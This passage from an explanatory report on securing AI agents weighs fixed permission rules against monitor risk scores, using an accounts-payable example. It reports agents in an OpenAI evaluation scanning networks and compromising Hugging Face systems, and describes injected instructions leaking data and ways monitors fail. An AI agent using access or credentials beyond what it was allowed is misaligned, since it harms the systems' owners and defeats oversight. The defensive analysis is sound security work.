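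In the OpenAI case, monitoring detected suspicious network scanning on 27 June, but the evaluation continued, and the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems in July. The monitor worked, but there was no rule for restricting the agents' access when it raised a warning.

In the other two cases, people relied on a boundary that didn't exist. Raftari concludes that a company has to verify the boundary while the agent is running. For example, before each payment run, the company could have a test program try to reach a forbidden address from the agent's environment, and cancel the run if the program succeeds. Raftari also recommends enforcing limits on outgoing traffic independently of the agent and restricting which credentials it can use, since finding a password doesn't give an agent permission to use it.

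The company should also set some limits outside its own policy decision point, because an attacker who compromises that component can change every limit stored in it. A daily maximum set at the bank would still hold, as long as the software managing the agent can't raise it.

### Do fixed rules make risk scores unnecessary?

If rules can stop every attack in a test where the attacker controls the model, a company may see no reason to add a monitor that attackers can fool. Email 20 supports this objection because two rules stop the attack without using the monitor's score of 0.7. One requires bank accounts to come from the ledger, which stops the fraudulent payment. The other lets only employees read the ledger, which stops the leak.

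A fixed permission can block an action without predicting whether the agent will attempt it. For example, a payment system can refuse any payment above $10,000 when the request arrives. *SoK* argues that fixed permissions can't control an agent, partly because of a mathematical proof that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. The proof rules out certifying an arbitrary agent as safe in advance, but it doesn't rule out blocking a forbidden action when the agent attempts it.

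The other part of the argument, that an agent can do harm with access it is allowed to have, is stronger. *SoK* notes that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarize meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message. Labels on the data can block some of these leaks, but only if the labels are right. Kolluri and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover attacks through trusted sources or the model's own errors and misunderstandings.

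The accounts-payable company would still face several kinds of harm that its rules permit.

| Harm | Why the rules permit it | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A real supplier inflates an invoice | The account is on file and the amount is below the limit | A comparison with the order or with past invoices |
| Someone has already put a false account number in the ledger | The rules treat the ledger as trusted | A call to the supplier when its account changes |
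| The agent reads $940 as $9,400 | No attacker is involved and the payment is within the limits | A second reading of the invoice |

Most entries in the last column are not risk scores. Matching an invoice to an order is another fixed rule, and calling a supplier is a clerk's job. A monitor could help with the first case when there is no order to compare, or with the third if it reads the invoice separately. It would be less useful against the false account number, because the resulting payment looks like any other. The rules leave some harm uncovered, but a monitor would not necessarily catch it. Costa, Kolluri and Kim and their colleagues compared their rules with other defences or with no defence, but not with the same rules plus a monitor.

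The other argument for risk scores is that rules alone leave some work unfinished. FLOWSH without approvals finished 59 per cent of runs instead of 94, and FIDES finished about half of the banking tasks. But letting a low score override a rule would break the subtract-only rule and make the worst case depend on the monitor again, even if the override were meant only for harmless actions.

The company can recover some of this work more safely by using the score to rank blocked requests for a clerk to review. It could also start with a looser rule, such as allowing payments to any account on file, and have the monitor withdraw that permission when the score rises. If the monitor then fails, the attacker can do no more than the looser rule allows, so the company should adopt that rule only if it could bear the loss without a monitor.
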